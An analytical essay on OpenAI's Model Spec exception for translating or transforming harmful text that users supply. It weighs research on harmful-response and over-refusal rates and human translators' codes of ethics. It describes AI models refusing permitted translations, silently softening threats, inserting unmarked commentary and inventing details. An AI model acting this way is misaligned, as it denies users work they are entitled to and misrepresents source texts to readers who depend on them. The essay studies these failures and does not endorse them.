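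In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The approved answer labels the quotation as propaganda and criticises it, while an answer that repeats the slogan without criticism counts as a violation. That makes sense when the assistant chooses the quotation, but if it took the same approach to translating a legal document, it would insert commentary into the text. A model could learn to do this if its training included many examples like this one and few plain translations of hateful text.

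Extremist pamphlets are a harder case. Translating an ISIS recruiting leaflet into French in effect produces a leaflet for a new audience, and OpenAI forbids content that aids violent extremism. The exception allows an intelligence analyst to get the translation, but it also allows a recruiter to get it by not saying what it is for.

Under a separate rule on illicit behaviour, the assistant should refuse a recruiter who explains why he wants a translation. When users reveal an illegal purpose, it should withhold even information it would otherwise have provided, but it should not ask about their purpose in order to decide. It should therefore translate a landlord's threat if he pastes it in without comment, but not if he adds that he wants to frighten his tenant.

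In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that refusing users who say they plan to commit a crime teaches them to look less suspicious and try again. It probably does, but the alternative is to help them despite what they said, and such a statement is one of the few pieces of evidence a model gets about a user's purpose.

### Where the exception stops

The assistant may translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format the user's text, or improve its grammar. Its output must come from that text. It must not add disallowed content, fill in missing parts, or clarify or correct instructions for doing harm.

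If someone uploads a photograph of a Portuguese page about making explosives, with one quantity smudged and another wrong, the assistant should leave the smudged quantity blank and translate the wrong one as written. People normally want the opposite from text recognition, where a dictionary check corrects likely misreadings.

It is also difficult to do consistently. If a Portuguese verb could mean either "heat" or "dry", the translator has to choose one, and a good translator would choose the meaning that makes chemical sense. That is the kind of help OpenAI wants to withhold. OpenAI also allows improvements to grammar but forbids improvements to a plan for illicit activity, and correcting the grammar of a garbled instruction may improve the plan by making the instruction usable.

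The user also has to supply the text itself. The assistant may not use a link, reference or title to fetch disallowed material and then transform it. This follows from OpenAI's reasoning, since somebody who knows the title of a bomb-making manual might not have a copy.

The exception is no broader for users with good intentions. For example, an assistant can summarise a dangerous document for a researcher but can't complete it, however worthwhile the research.

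The exception covers information, not actions. If a user describes a break-in to a company's server in plain English and asks the assistant to "translate" the description into commands and run them, the exception doesn't apply, even though the user calls the task translation.

Under a separate rule in the Spec, quoted passages and attached files have no authority over the assistant, which should treat any instructions in them as information. If the witness's statement contains the line "leave out the next paragraph", the assistant should translate that line and then the next paragraph.

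### Two easy examples

OpenAI illustrates the exception with two requests. In one, the user wants to know how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it. The assistant should provide the translation, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. In the other, the user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, which the assistant should provide.

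The German question hardly needs an exception, because it contains no instructions for making or doing anything. The example is mainly a warning against refusing whenever the word "weed" appears.

The directory is a better test because it contains personal data, and the table makes that data easier to misuse. Somebody could load the phone numbers into a program that sends bulk messages. OpenAI accepts this risk because the user already had the numbers.

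Neither example contains a slur, a threat or a dangerous instruction, which are the cases where a model most needs guidance. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about the Spec's examples in general, calling them "most convenient world" cases, in which the right answer is obvious. He asks for examples that show where the limits are. A threatening letter that the user cannot read and a recipe with a line missing would both be good examples.

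### What has changed since February 2025

The exception has barely changed. OpenAI (2025) published it on 12 February 2025 in the same words it used in October, and OpenAI (2025) repeated them in April. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the surrounding rules in September 2025 by renaming its top level of authority from "platform" to "root" and placing it above system messages, which had previously had equal rank.

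By October OpenAI had moved the rule on erotica and gore down to the system level, where it can vary the rule between products and age groups. It had also added the phrase "from an objective point of view" to the permissions for quoting and discussing hateful and extremist material. If the exception didn't cover hate speech, that phrase would be a problem for translators, because a faithful translation of a hateful sermon keeps the preacher's point of view.

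The September update also replaced flat refusals with safe completions, in which the assistant offers whatever help it safely can. This works well for somebody who asks for a recruiting pamphlet, because the assistant can describe how such pamphlets manipulate people. It works less well for translation, because the closest safe alternative is often a summary, which would mislead a reader who took it for the full text.

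OpenAI updated the Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those updates mention protections for teenagers and the handling of false premises, among other things, but not the exception. Both summaries also mention small edits without listing them.

Models do not always follow the published rules. OpenAI calls the Spec a target and usually writes it to describe behaviour it expects up to three months ahead. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec forbade. It describes the remaining gaps as significant. In OpenAI's own tests, overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those rates cover the whole Spec, so they don't show how often a model translates what it should.

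### OpenAI's argument, and how well it holds

OpenAI defends the exception by arguing that users already have the text, so transforming it adds minimal risk. It also argues that many simpler tools can translate, format, encode or check spelling, and that people have legitimate reasons to process unpleasant material.

The comparison can be written as a formula. Let *h* be the harm to expect if a user gets a usable version of the text, and let *a* be the chance that the user would get an equally usable version without the assistant. The harm that the assistant adds is then:

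added harm = (1 − *a*) × *h*

If the user can already read the text, *a* is 1 and the assistant adds nothing. If the user can't read it but has a 95% chance of getting it translated elsewhere, the assistant adds 5% of *h*.

The claim that users already have the text is convincing for formatting and spell-checking but much weaker for translation, because users may not be able to read the text they have. A Russian explosives manual is nearly useless to somebody who reads only English, so an assistant that translates it helps that person almost as much as if it had written the manual.

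The best reply is that the person still had to find the manual, and that the assistant adds no expertise. A translation keeps the manual's errors, whereas an assistant that writes its own instructions could correct them, adapt the method to the equipment available and answer questions when something fails. This difference explains why OpenAI forbids the assistant to correct or complete anything, but it matters little when the manual is accurate.

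Some of the people who cannot read a text have the best reasons to want it translated. A woman who receives a threat in a foreign language needs to know what it says before she can decide whether to call the police. A rule that withheld translations from everyone who couldn't read the original would exclude her, the lawyer in Leeds, and almost everyone else who needs a translator.

The case for translation therefore depends mainly on the availability of other tools. This is currently a strong argument, because the main commercial translators do not refuse texts, and their word filters target swear words, so they would rarely flag an explosives manual. Anyone turned away by an assistant can usually paste the same page into one of these translators.

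That could change if more translation products run on general models that have learned to refuse. Companies could also end up relying on a circular excuse, with each one saying that its own translator adds no risk because the others are available. To avoid this, Mowshowitz suggests asking whether the information substantially enables a harm, or makes it easier, compared with a world in which all AIs refused to provide it.

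The best reply is that companies can't recall software people already have. Meta released its translation model NLLB for anyone to download, and existing copies will keep working whatever filters Meta or other companies add to their online services. This sets a lower limit on *a*, though the limit varies by language and by how good the translation has to be. An assistant still adds something where it translates much better than the free alternatives.

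The availability of other translation tools can't by itself show that helping is right, because it reduces the benefit of helping by the same proportion as the harm. If another translator is easily available, a refusal does little to stop the neighbour or hurt the lawyer.

The deciding factor may be that the two kinds of user behave differently after a refusal. A person determined to threaten somebody will probably try a second tool, while a frightened recipient may give up or assume that the message is too dangerous to open again. If so, *a* is higher for people with bad intentions, and refusals mostly harm those with good intentions. This is a better argument for the exception than the one OpenAI gives, but it rests on a guess about behaviour that somebody ought to test.

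OpenAI's two reasons also cover different tasks. Its list of things simpler tools can do leaves out summarising, paraphrasing and classifying, all of which the exception permits. This hardly matters for a document in the user's own language, because the user could read it. But neither reason fully justifies an English summary of a 300-page Russian manual. The user can't read the original, and a classic translator would return 300 pages of English, whereas the assistant saves days of reading by picking out the few pages that matter.

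Whether that saving is dangerous depends on *h*. A translated insult can do only limited harm, and the benefit of understanding it is often larger. For a weapon that could kill thousands, even a twentieth of *h* is an enormous harm. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction. He strongly agrees with the exception for sensitive content but is less sure that transforming restricted content is always fine, though he accepts the rule for now.

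On a literal reading, the exception covers instructions for biological and chemical weapons, because OpenAI lists them among the information hazards in its restricted category. But OpenAI also commits to never letting its models facilitate the creation of such weapons, and it tells the assistant to do nothing when two root-level principles conflict. An assistant would therefore have good grounds in the Spec for refusing to translate a competent bioweapon manual. Moving such manuals into the prohibited category would be clearer than relying on the rule about conflicts.

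### What OpenAI leaves to the product

Under OpenAI's rules, the assistant should assume that users have the right to supply their text. OpenAI leaves detecting misuse to the "system level", here meaning the product layer around the model, because the model will often lack the context to decide. It mentions blocking specific requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports about unauthorised content.

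Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI similarly divides the work between the assistant and system-level measures. The assistant should refuse to advise a shoplifter on avoiding capture, but it may tell a shopkeeper about common methods of theft. If a thief poses as a shopkeeper, OpenAI classes this as human misuse rather than a fault in the model, and says it may act against the thief's account. It also handles spam and scams mainly at the system level, because the harm depends on how people use the text.

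Because of this division, users cannot tell from the Spec what a product will show them. A model might follow the exception while a filter blocks the translation. OpenAI has a good rule for cases where local law forces the assistant to leave out material that the Spec would allow. The assistant must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. The lawyer would benefit from the same notice whenever a model or filter removed part of her client's statement, whatever the reason.

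For their translation services, Amazon and Microsoft rely mainly on terms of use and on filters their customers choose. OpenAI also has usage policies, and for most texts the exception for translation makes its assistant behave much like those older tools. The assistant should still refuse to translate sexual material involving minors, even for a prosecutor. It should also refuse to help a user who says they intend to commit a crime, whereas a translation program would translate that statement.

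## What do assistants do when the text they are given is harmful?

Under OpenAI's published rules, its assistant should translate most of the harmful text that users supply. Researchers have tested how models from several companies handle such text, but they disagree about whether the models should refuse to translate it. One study counts a refusal as a success, and another counts it as an error.

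### A test in which translating is the failure

Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, gave nine models 1,357 harmful passages with instructions that were harmless by themselves, such as to translate or summarise the text. They wanted to know whether a model would stop when it reached the harmful material, as they think a conscientious person would.

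A model without the usual safety training wrote the passages. It first wrote questions in ten categories of harm, covering harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers kept 50 questions per category and had the model answer each one five times, which produced 2,500 passages. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 1,357 passages as harmful, and these became the test set. Two people checked 400 of them and agreed that all were harmful.

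Each model then performed nine tasks on every passage, producing 12,213 answers, and the same classifier judged the answers. For each task, the researchers calculated a harmful response rate:

harmful response rate = *h* / *t*

Here *t* is the number of passages and *h* is the number for which the classifier flagged the model's answer. The table shows the average across the nine models. The last column shows how closely the flagged answers followed the user's passage, as scored by another model from 1 to 5.

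| Task | Harmful response rate | Closeness to the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into traditional Chinese | 0.512 | 4.9 |
| Summarise in detail | 0.400 | 5.0 |
| Explain with examples | 0.352 | 4.9 |
| Write a story based on the passage | 0.325 | 4.8 |
| Polish | 0.319 | 4.9 |
| Extend | 0.268 | 4.8 |
| Suggest how to spread the ideas | 0.145 | 4.6 |
| Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the same style | 0.095 | 3.0 |
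| Write posts about that group on the same topic | 0.071 | 3.2 |

Translation had the highest rate of flagged answers, at just over half of the passages. Averaged over all nine tasks, the rate was 0.355 for GPT-5.2 and 0.389 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The much older GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest average, 0.448, and Meta's Llama 3 had the lowest, 0.043.

Chu and colleagues note that newer models are not always safer by this measure, since GPT-5.2 scored worse than GPT-4 Turbo, at 0.217. However, OpenAI's rules now treat refusing a permitted translation as a violation, so some of the increase may be due to the newer model following that policy more closely.

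### Why an accurate translation scores badly

The test consists of passages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged. An accurate translation has the same content, so the same classifier will normally flag it too, and the test will count it as harmful. A classic translation program would therefore score close to 1, while a broken one that produced gibberish would score close to 0.

The translation scores still allow a rough estimate of how often a model translated the passages. Let *p* be the share of passages that a model translates accurately, and let *c* be the share of accurate translations that the classifier flags. If the classifier flags little else, then:

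harmful response rate ≈ *p* × *c*

Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.956 on translation. Since *p* cannot exceed 1, *c* must be at least about 0.956. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.614. If the classifier treated Gemini's translations the same way as Qwen3's, Gemini accurately translated between 61% and 64% of the passages.

The rate doesn't show what Gemini produced for the remaining third or so. A refusal, a softened version and a translation with the worst sentences missing could all count as harmless. One answer reproduced in the paper describes a racist passage, lists its slurs with most of the letters blanked out and advises against using them. Both the classifier and the human checkers rated it harmless. It might be an adequate summary, but someone who asked for a translation would not have received one.

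It matters less that a model wrote the passages, because real posts produced similar results. The researchers compared 184 real posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, with model-rewritten versions. GPT-5.2 gave flagged answers in an average of 3.27 of the nine tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones, and the other models showed similarly small differences.

The passages also came with no context, which is a bigger limitation. A court exhibit usually has a case number, and a victim who forwards a threat often explains who sent it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that real requests may differ in tone, length, framing and intent, and advise caution about the absolute rates.

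The results also depend heavily on the type of harm. On average, the models gave flagged answers in 4.8 of the nine tasks for graphic violence and 0.9 for hate. But the classifier's violence categories cover any depiction of death or injury, so they could include an accurate war report. Gemini 3 Pro gave flagged answers in 7.2 tasks for graphic violence and 0.6 for self-harm instructions. That gap suggests it already takes content into account during ordinary tasks and is strict where a reader could most easily get hurt.

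The results are more worrying for tasks that require new material. When asked to write posts about an invented ethnic group in the style of the passage, Gemini 3 Pro gave flagged answers for 41.4% of passages. Those answers scored only 1.8 for closeness, so the model had supplied much of their content. GPT-5.2 gave flagged answers for 5.2% of passages on the same task, but for 35.4% when asked to extend them. OpenAI's transformation exception does not cover extending a text. People who disagree about translation could still agree that many of these answers were failures.

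### A test in which refusing is the failure

Maskey and colleagues count it as an error when an assistant refuses to translate the question about chlorine gas. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on five tasks: translation, judging the sentiment of a text, answering questions from documents, decoding simple ciphers and rephrasing. They used GPT-4o to sort the responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals.

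The researchers then examined what happened inside the model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. Prompts that the model handles in similar ways tend to have similar lists.

The model's internal pattern was much the same across the directly harmful requests it refused. When it wrongly refused a request, known as over-refusal, the pattern varied with the task. Wrongly refused translation requests produced patterns much like those of the translation requests it had fulfilled, and wrongly refused sentiment requests resembled other sentiment requests. A simple classifier could identify the task with 99% accuracy by the sixth layer, but the difference between answering and over-refusing emerged more gradually in the middle layers.

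If this holds for other models, developers may need to correct over-refusal separately for each task. A model that has learned to judge the sentiment of an abusive message might still refuse to translate it. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the harmful requests came from a different collection than the merely sensitive ones. Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that the two types of refusal may have been easier to separate partly because the requests were worded differently.

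Training data may also affect how assistants respond. Chu and colleagues reviewed 500 examples from a large public collection that developers use to train models on human preferences, and found none that resembled translation. Such data would give a model little guidance on harmful text in translation requests, so the model would have to generalise from other requests.

### One letter, two verdicts

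Suppose the neighbour in Porto sends the witness a letter in Portuguese that says, "I will kill you if you talk to the police again." Her lawyer asks an assistant to translate it into English. The table shows how three possible answers would probably fare.

| The assistant's answer | Chu and colleagues' test | Maskey and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| "I will kill you if you talk to the police again." | Harmful, so a failure | An answer, so a success |
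| "I can't help with this text." | Harmless, so a success | A refusal, so an error |
| "I will be very upset if you talk to the police again." | Harmless, so a success | An answer, so a success |

Chu and colleagues check whether the answer is harmful, and Maskey and colleagues check whether the model answered, but neither study checks whether the translation is accurate. The accurate translation and the refusal each pass one test and fail the other. Only the third answer is likely to pass both, although it is the worst for the lawyer because it turns a death threat into a complaint.

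### Is refusing to translate a success or an error?

Chu and colleagues support refusing with the example of an English text that describes ways to bully somebody. A French translation would make it useful to bullies who read only French. If a model had to comply with a request just because it was for a translation, it would have to translate a suicide manual for anyone who pasted one in.

Models can often recognise harmful text when told to look for it. In a test with 94 hateful passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo translated all of them when simply told to translate, but only 27.7% when told to check the text for violations first. With the same instruction to check, five other models each translated less than 5%. The researchers conclude that models sometimes process harmful text because nothing prompts them to assess it. They also appeal to the professional ethics of human translators.

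They do not propose refusing every unpleasant text. They think over-refusal cannot occur in their test, because the passages are too severe to belong even in an educational or explanatory setting, but they accept that it could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of what a slur means.

People have good reasons besides education to translate harmful text. Police need to know exactly what a threat says, and a moderator needs to read a harassing post before removing it. In both cases, accurate translation matters more when the text is more severe.

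The view of Maskey and colleagues fits these cases better, because a request to translate a text doesn't show that the user agrees with it. Their approach also avoids penalising accuracy, whereas under Chu and colleagues' test, a developer could improve a model's score by making it a worse translator.

The two studies also used different kinds of text. Maskey and colleagues give short examples, including the question about chlorine gas, which doesn't explain how to make the gas. Chu and colleagues used passages of a few hundred words that answered harmful questions. A person could consistently want an assistant to translate the question but refuse to translate a recipe for the gas.

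For longer texts, the case for refusing to translate depends partly on what a new reader gains from the translation. It is much stronger for instructions than for threats or insults, with propaganda in between.

By this standard, assistants would be wrong to refuse much of the material that Chu and colleagues used. Their argument is strongest for harmful instructions, but only one of their ten categories is specifically about instructions. That category covers self-harm and makes up about a sixth of the passages. There is no separate category for weapons or drugs.

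### Refusals to clean up hate speech

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to soften the text. A forum moderator might ask for a civil version of an abusive comment so that the discussion can continue. Refusing is hard to defend, because the task makes the text less harmful.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) tested nine models on three English collections of toxic text totaling roughly 47,000 examples. They instructed each model to "detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning" and used Microsoft's Phi-4 model to judge the results.

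All nine models refused some of these requests, at rates from about 3% to 32%. On the ParaDetox collection, rates ranged from 3.7% for Mistral AI's Mixtral to 20.1% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. On the Davidson collection, they ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for a smaller Mistral model.

Examples in the third collection, HateXplain, mention social groups much more often, and they produced the most refusals. GPT-4o mini refused 11.8% of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo 19.4%, the smaller Mistral model 26.4% and Mixtral 32.5%. Mixtral had the lowest refusal rate on one collection and the highest on another, so a single refusal rate is little use for judging a model without a description of the texts.

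These figures include partial refusals, in which the model rewrites the text but adds moral advice, so they are higher than a count of outright refusals would be. Including partial refusals is reasonable for this task because a website that posts the model's output automatically would publish the advice as part of somebody's comment. Phi-4 was an imperfect judge. In a sample of 200 outputs, it agreed with one human checker 83.5% of the time, while two human checkers agreed with each other 94.5% of the time.

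Im and colleagues also asked whether models refused more often when the abuse targeted certain groups. For each type of target, they calculated a bias ratio:

bias ratio = share of the refused texts / share of all the texts

If attacks on nationality made up 10% of all the texts and 16.3% of the refused ones, the ratio would be 1.63. A ratio above 1 means models refused that kind of text more often than average.

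| Target of the abuse | Average bias ratio |
|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Disability and ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

Social class, culture, sexual orientation and race or ethnicity had ratios between 1.16 and 1.30. A high ratio doesn't prove that a model treats equally abusive texts differently, because the models refused texts more often when they were more toxic, and the ratio doesn't adjust for toxicity. Attacks on nationality may have been more toxic on average. Either way, a moderator who relied on these models would get less help with abuse aimed at foreigners than with abuse aimed at women.

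Swear words did much less to explain refusals. In HateXplain, only about a fifth of the refused texts contained one. Text length and grammatical complexity made little consistent difference.

The researchers repeated the test with five of the smaller models in other languages. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues suspect that the low Chinese rate reflects a failure to detect hateful content rather than better judgment. The texts came from a different collection in each language, so either the language or the material could explain the differences.

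### Refused, softened and annotated news

In about September 2023, the GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, described the clearest examples of assistants changing a translation. The models it used are long out of date.

The GDELT Project's *When Machine Translation Begins To Encode "Values"* reports three problems with using language models to translate news. Some models refused to translate mainstream articles because the story conflicted with the values of the company that made the model. Others changed the tone. A model might turn "Bidenomics" into "President Biden's economic policies", which could make an attack on the president read like neutral commentary. In more extreme cases, models rewrote Kremlin statements so that they praised the Ukrainian government and condemned Putin.

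The third problem was unmarked commentary. In GDELT's illustration, a Russian official says that Russia will stay in Ukraine until it has removed all the Nazis. The model translates the sentence, then adds that the claim is false and that Russia is using it to justify an unprovoked invasion. The addition is fair comment, but nothing separates it from the official's words. An analyst searching thousands of speeches would find an apparent confession by the Russian government and might spend hours investigating it.

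GDELT also published a small test of refusals, *More Experiments With LLM Translation*, which gave two paragraphs of a Chinese news story to PaLM, Google's main language model at the time. The story was about a child who cut off a large piece of a customer's hair in a beauty salon, and it reported the compensation and some readers' jokes. Google's service blocked 6 of 11 attempts and gave no reason beyond a general "blocked" label. ChatGPT translated the passage every time. The text was the same in every attempt, so whether a PaLM user got a translation was largely a matter of chance.

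In *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation*, GDELT argued that refusals to translate distort the news as a whole. It reported that models blocked coverage of Islam, indigenous peoples, women's issues, LGBTQ+ issues and discrimination far more often than other topics. Readers of the translated news would therefore see less of the discrimination that the original articles documented.

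GDELT gave no figures for this claim. Later results from Im and colleagues support part of it, since their models disproportionately refused texts that attacked people's religion or sexual orientation. Im and colleagues found the opposite for gender and sex. But rewriting hate speech and translating the news are different tasks, so neither result proves or disproves the other.

Models have improved a great deal since then. In January 2026, the GDELT Project's *A Transformative New Chapter* announced that Gemini had translated more than 2.4 million television broadcasts into English, and the total reached about 3 million a month later. In GDELT's tests, described in *A Major Breakthrough In Translation Scalability*, Gemini did not omit or invent text at a measurable rate when given suitable instructions. About 10% of attempts failed because they lost timing information, an error that software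 could easily detect. GDELT does not mention refusals, and if Gemini had blocked ordinary news as often as PaLM did, it would have left obvious gaps.

The check for lost timing information would not catch a sentence that a model had softened but timed correctly. In a separate comparison, *Translating Television News From Across The World*, the same fast version of Gemini made up a name for a ship in a report about an attack in the Red Sea, while slower versions, which reason before answering, did not. Refusals also continued into 2025. *LLMs for Translation* (2025) reports that Gemini's safety settings left parts of an Ottoman memoir untranslated.

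### Why silent softening can mislead more than refusal

Suppose the lawyer in Leeds has 200 messages from the neighbour, and 20 of them contain threats. If an assistant translates 195 accurately and refuses five of the threatening ones, she can send those five to a human translator and soon have all 20 translated.

If the assistant softens the same five threats instead, she receives 200 fluent translations, of which 15 contain threats and 185 look harmless. Even if she suspected a problem, she might have to check all 185 to find the five it softened.

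Softening also makes every affected message seem milder than the original, whereas an ordinary mistranslation can make a message seem milder, harsher or strange. A strange sentence may prompt the reader to check it, but a softened one reads naturally. Collecting more messages would not correct the lawyer's impression of the neighbour, because the new translations would have the same bias.

Some refusals are as hard to notice as softened translations. Software that translates thousands of articles overnight may discard any that the model refuses and pass on the rest. The person who reads the results sees no refusal message and may conclude that nobody reported on a subject. Developers can prevent this by listing the refused articles, but a softened article produces no error message to record.

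Softening a threat in translation can be better than refusing to translate it. A woman who receives a threat late at night may have no other translator available. A version that says "he is very angry and says he will come to your house" would lose the exact words but still warn her, whereas a refusal would not. The harm from softening depends on whether the translation keeps the facts she needs to act.

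A notice like the one OpenAI requires when local law forces an omission would remove much of the risk. If the assistant also marked its own comments as notes, nobody would attribute them to the speaker. Without these notices and notes, the lawyer can run the same text through a classic translation tool and compare the two versions. The tool's version may be clumsy, but if it has "kill" where the assistant wrote "upset", she knows to ask somebody who reads Portuguese.

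## Would a human translator refuse?

Chu and colleagues argue that assistants should stop when they encounter harmful text, and they use human translators as the model. They say the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) requires its members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as documents about making weapons. They also expect any morally conscious person who finds such material to stop work immediately and report it.

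Some translators would refuse. But the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters (IAPTI) has no rule requiring them to, and interpreters in courts and hospitals have to pass on offensive and threatening words in full.

### What IAPTI requires

Most of IAPTI's *Code of Ethics* is about fees, working standards and relations between colleagues. Clause 2.4 comes closest to a duty to refuse, barring members from practices that "might favor actions" harmful to the public interest, the law or the profession.

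That clause is broad enough to cover some translations. A member who translated a bomb manual for a stranger with a grudge would probably break it. But the clause is about what the work might help somebody do, and it doesn't mention weapons or any other subject. A member who translated the same manual for a bomb-disposal team would be serving the public interest.

IAPTI also does not tell members to report what they find. The next clause requires them to keep clients' material confidential unless *force majeure*, a legal term for events outside anyone's control, makes disclosure unavoidable. A member who took a client's alarming document to the police would have to argue that this exception applied. The only people members must report are colleagues whose conduct seems to harm the profession.

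### What other associations ask of translators

IAPTI's code is fairly typical. *Moral ambiguity* (McDonough Dolmaya, 2011) compared 17 codes, 16 from associations in 15 countries and one from their international federation. The only duties common to all 17 were to keep confidences and to turn down work beyond one's competence.

Five of the 17 codes, from Argentina, Guatemala, Ireland, South Africa and the UK, prohibit work that may serve illegal, immoral or similar purposes. Chu and colleagues expect a translator to stop and report, but only the Irish and British codes also require members to inform the authorities or the association.

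All five prohibitions depend on what the client wants the translation for, but none requires translators to ask. The Guatemalan association says translators need not ask and should refuse only if they know for certain that the purpose is dishonest. McDonough Dolmaya points out that translators can always say afterwards that they didn't know the purpose.

OpenAI likewise tells its assistant not to ask. But the text can be evidence of the purpose. Under the Irish and British codes, a translator only has to believe that the client's purpose is illegal, and a stranger's request for a bomb manual in plain English might be enough. This is the best support in the codes for Chu and colleagues, though it applies to manuals far more than to threats.

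Freelance translators can also turn work down for personal reasons. The Irish association advises members not to accept work that offends their moral or personal beliefs. The Australian Institute of Interpreters and Translators (AUSIT, 2012) tells members to decline a job, or offer to withdraw from it, if their beliefs would make it hard to stay impartial. AUSIT's concern here is the quality of the translation, since somebody who detests a text may translate it badly.

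### Why a courtroom interpreter may not change an answer

Interpreters work with speech, usually while the speakers wait, and their codes are stricter about completeness. California Courts' *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2025) tells them to interpret profanity as profanity, and judges' instructions to them cover "slang, vulgarisms, and epithets". They must also reproduce a speaker's mistakes, repetitions and double negatives. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Code of Ethics* says that the US federal courts require a rendering that "preserves the level of language used". The Iowa Judicial Branch's *Code of Professional Conduct for Court Interpreters and Translators* (2017) requires interpreters to include statements that seem obscene, rambling or incoherent.

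Medical interpreters have a similar duty. In the United States, the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC) sets voluntary standards for them. Under its *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005), they should repeat everything, even if it seems "redundant, irrelevant, or rude". NCIHC is now revising its code, and the *Prompts and Examples* published with the draft keeps that rule.

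| Code | Offensive words | Declining or withdrawing | Disclosing a danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPTI | No specific rule | Must avoid practices that might favour harm | Only in *force majeure* |
| AUSIT | Must not soften them | Should decline or offer to withdraw if beliefs threaten impartiality | If the client agrees or the law requires it |
| Iowa courts | Must interpret them | Must report concerns about doing the job competently or ethically | Allowed, to prevent imminent death or injury |
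| NCIHC draft | Must convey them | Should withdraw if unable to be objective, but continue if there is no replacement | Required if a patient plans to hurt someone and won't tell the clinician |

The last column separates warning somebody about a threat from refusing to interpret it, which Chu and colleagues combine. An interpreter in Iowa may give a warning but still has to interpret the threat. If the neighbour from Porto told his interpreter in a court corridor that he planned to kill the witness, the interpreter could tell the neighbour's lawyer, or the judge if the neighbour had none.

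Declining a job differs from changing an answer in what other people can see. When a freelance translator turns down a manuscript, the author knows and can look for someone else. If an interpreter steps down during a trial, everyone in the room knows. Iowa's code calls such withdrawals disruptive and wasteful, but the court can find a replacement and the evidence is intact.

If the witness repeats the neighbour's slur in court and the interpreter says only "he insulted me", the judge receives false evidence without knowing it. According to California's standards for interpreters, judges, jurors and lawyers have only the interpretation to rely on. Freelancers have no right to falsify a text either. The British association lets members adapt a text for its readers but forbids them to mistranslate it knowingly, even if the client tells them to.

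Softening a speaker's words is acceptable in some settings. The Mendocino County Superior Court in California warns lawyers not to expect interpreters to "sanitize speech", though it says this is customary at international conferences. Softening a delegate's clumsy remark may help a meeting go smoothly, but in a criminal case the exact words may determine whether there was a threat.

Translators must also be free to refuse. McDonough Dolmaya cites the translation scholar Moira Inghilleri, who wrote about interpreters at the US detention camp in Guantánamo Bay. Some came under suspicion because they shared the detainees' language and religion. A code against accepting immoral work assumes that translators can safely decline it, and gives little help where the state has made the work legal.

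### Is an interpreter just a channel?

Strict rules about completeness are associated with what scholars call the conduit view, in which an interpreter is a channel that words pass through unchanged. California interpreters speak in the first person, saying "I saw him" and never "she says she saw him", and refer to themselves as "the interpreter". AUSIT states that its members are "not responsible for what clients say or write".

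If the conduit view were right, an interpreter would be no more responsible for relaying a threat than a telephone line is. The same reasoning would also excuse translation software.

The main criticism is that nobody can translate without making choices. The Irish association wants translations free of the translator's own interpretation, but McDonough Dolmaya objects that translators have to decide what the author was trying to say. Suppose the neighbour had shouted "Eu mato-te". This literally means "I kill you", which is unnatural in English. "I'm going to kill you" suggests a plan, while "I'll kill you" could come from an exasperated parent. The translator has to pick one, and a jury might react differently to each.

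In *Interpreting as Interaction* (1998), the linguist Cecilia Wadensjö studied recordings of interpreters working between Swedish and Russian in medical and police interviews. She found that the interpreters managed the conversation as well as translating it, for instance by asking for clarification and influencing who spoke next.

The codes accept some of this. Iowa's code says word-for-word interpretation is inappropriate when it distorts the meaning. NCIHC's draft tells interpreters to step in if the patient and doctor have probably misunderstood each other and neither has noticed, and to make clear that they are then speaking for themselves. The American Translators Association's *ATA Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) acknowledges that translators and interpreters have "a great deal of power".

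Practitioners disagree about how far to take the duty to interpret everything. *Time for a Paradigm Shift, Part III*, a blog post from NAJIT, the US association of court interpreters and translators, argues that NAJIT's code is about outcomes rather than processes. In *Must we interpret everything said in a courtroom?*, Torres (2016) calls it "quite a stretch" to describe interpreting everything as an established standard, although California's court rules require it for parties and witnesses.

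The criticism is right, but it makes translators responsible only for how they translate. The neighbour's decision to threaten someone is still his own.

### One threat, translated twice

The sociologist Erving Goffman separated these responsibilities in his 1979 essay "Footing", reprinted in *Forms of Talk* (1981). He split the ordinary idea of a speaker into three roles. The animator produces the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position the words express. A president who reads out a speechwriter's text is its animator and principal, and the speechwriter is its author.

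A translator is the animator of the English version and, because translation involves choices, partly its author. The translator is not its principal.

Whether the threat is used or only mentioned is a separate matter. The witness only mentions her neighbour's threat when she quotes it in her statement to the police, but the neighbour uses it when he sends the same sentence to his English-speaking tenant.

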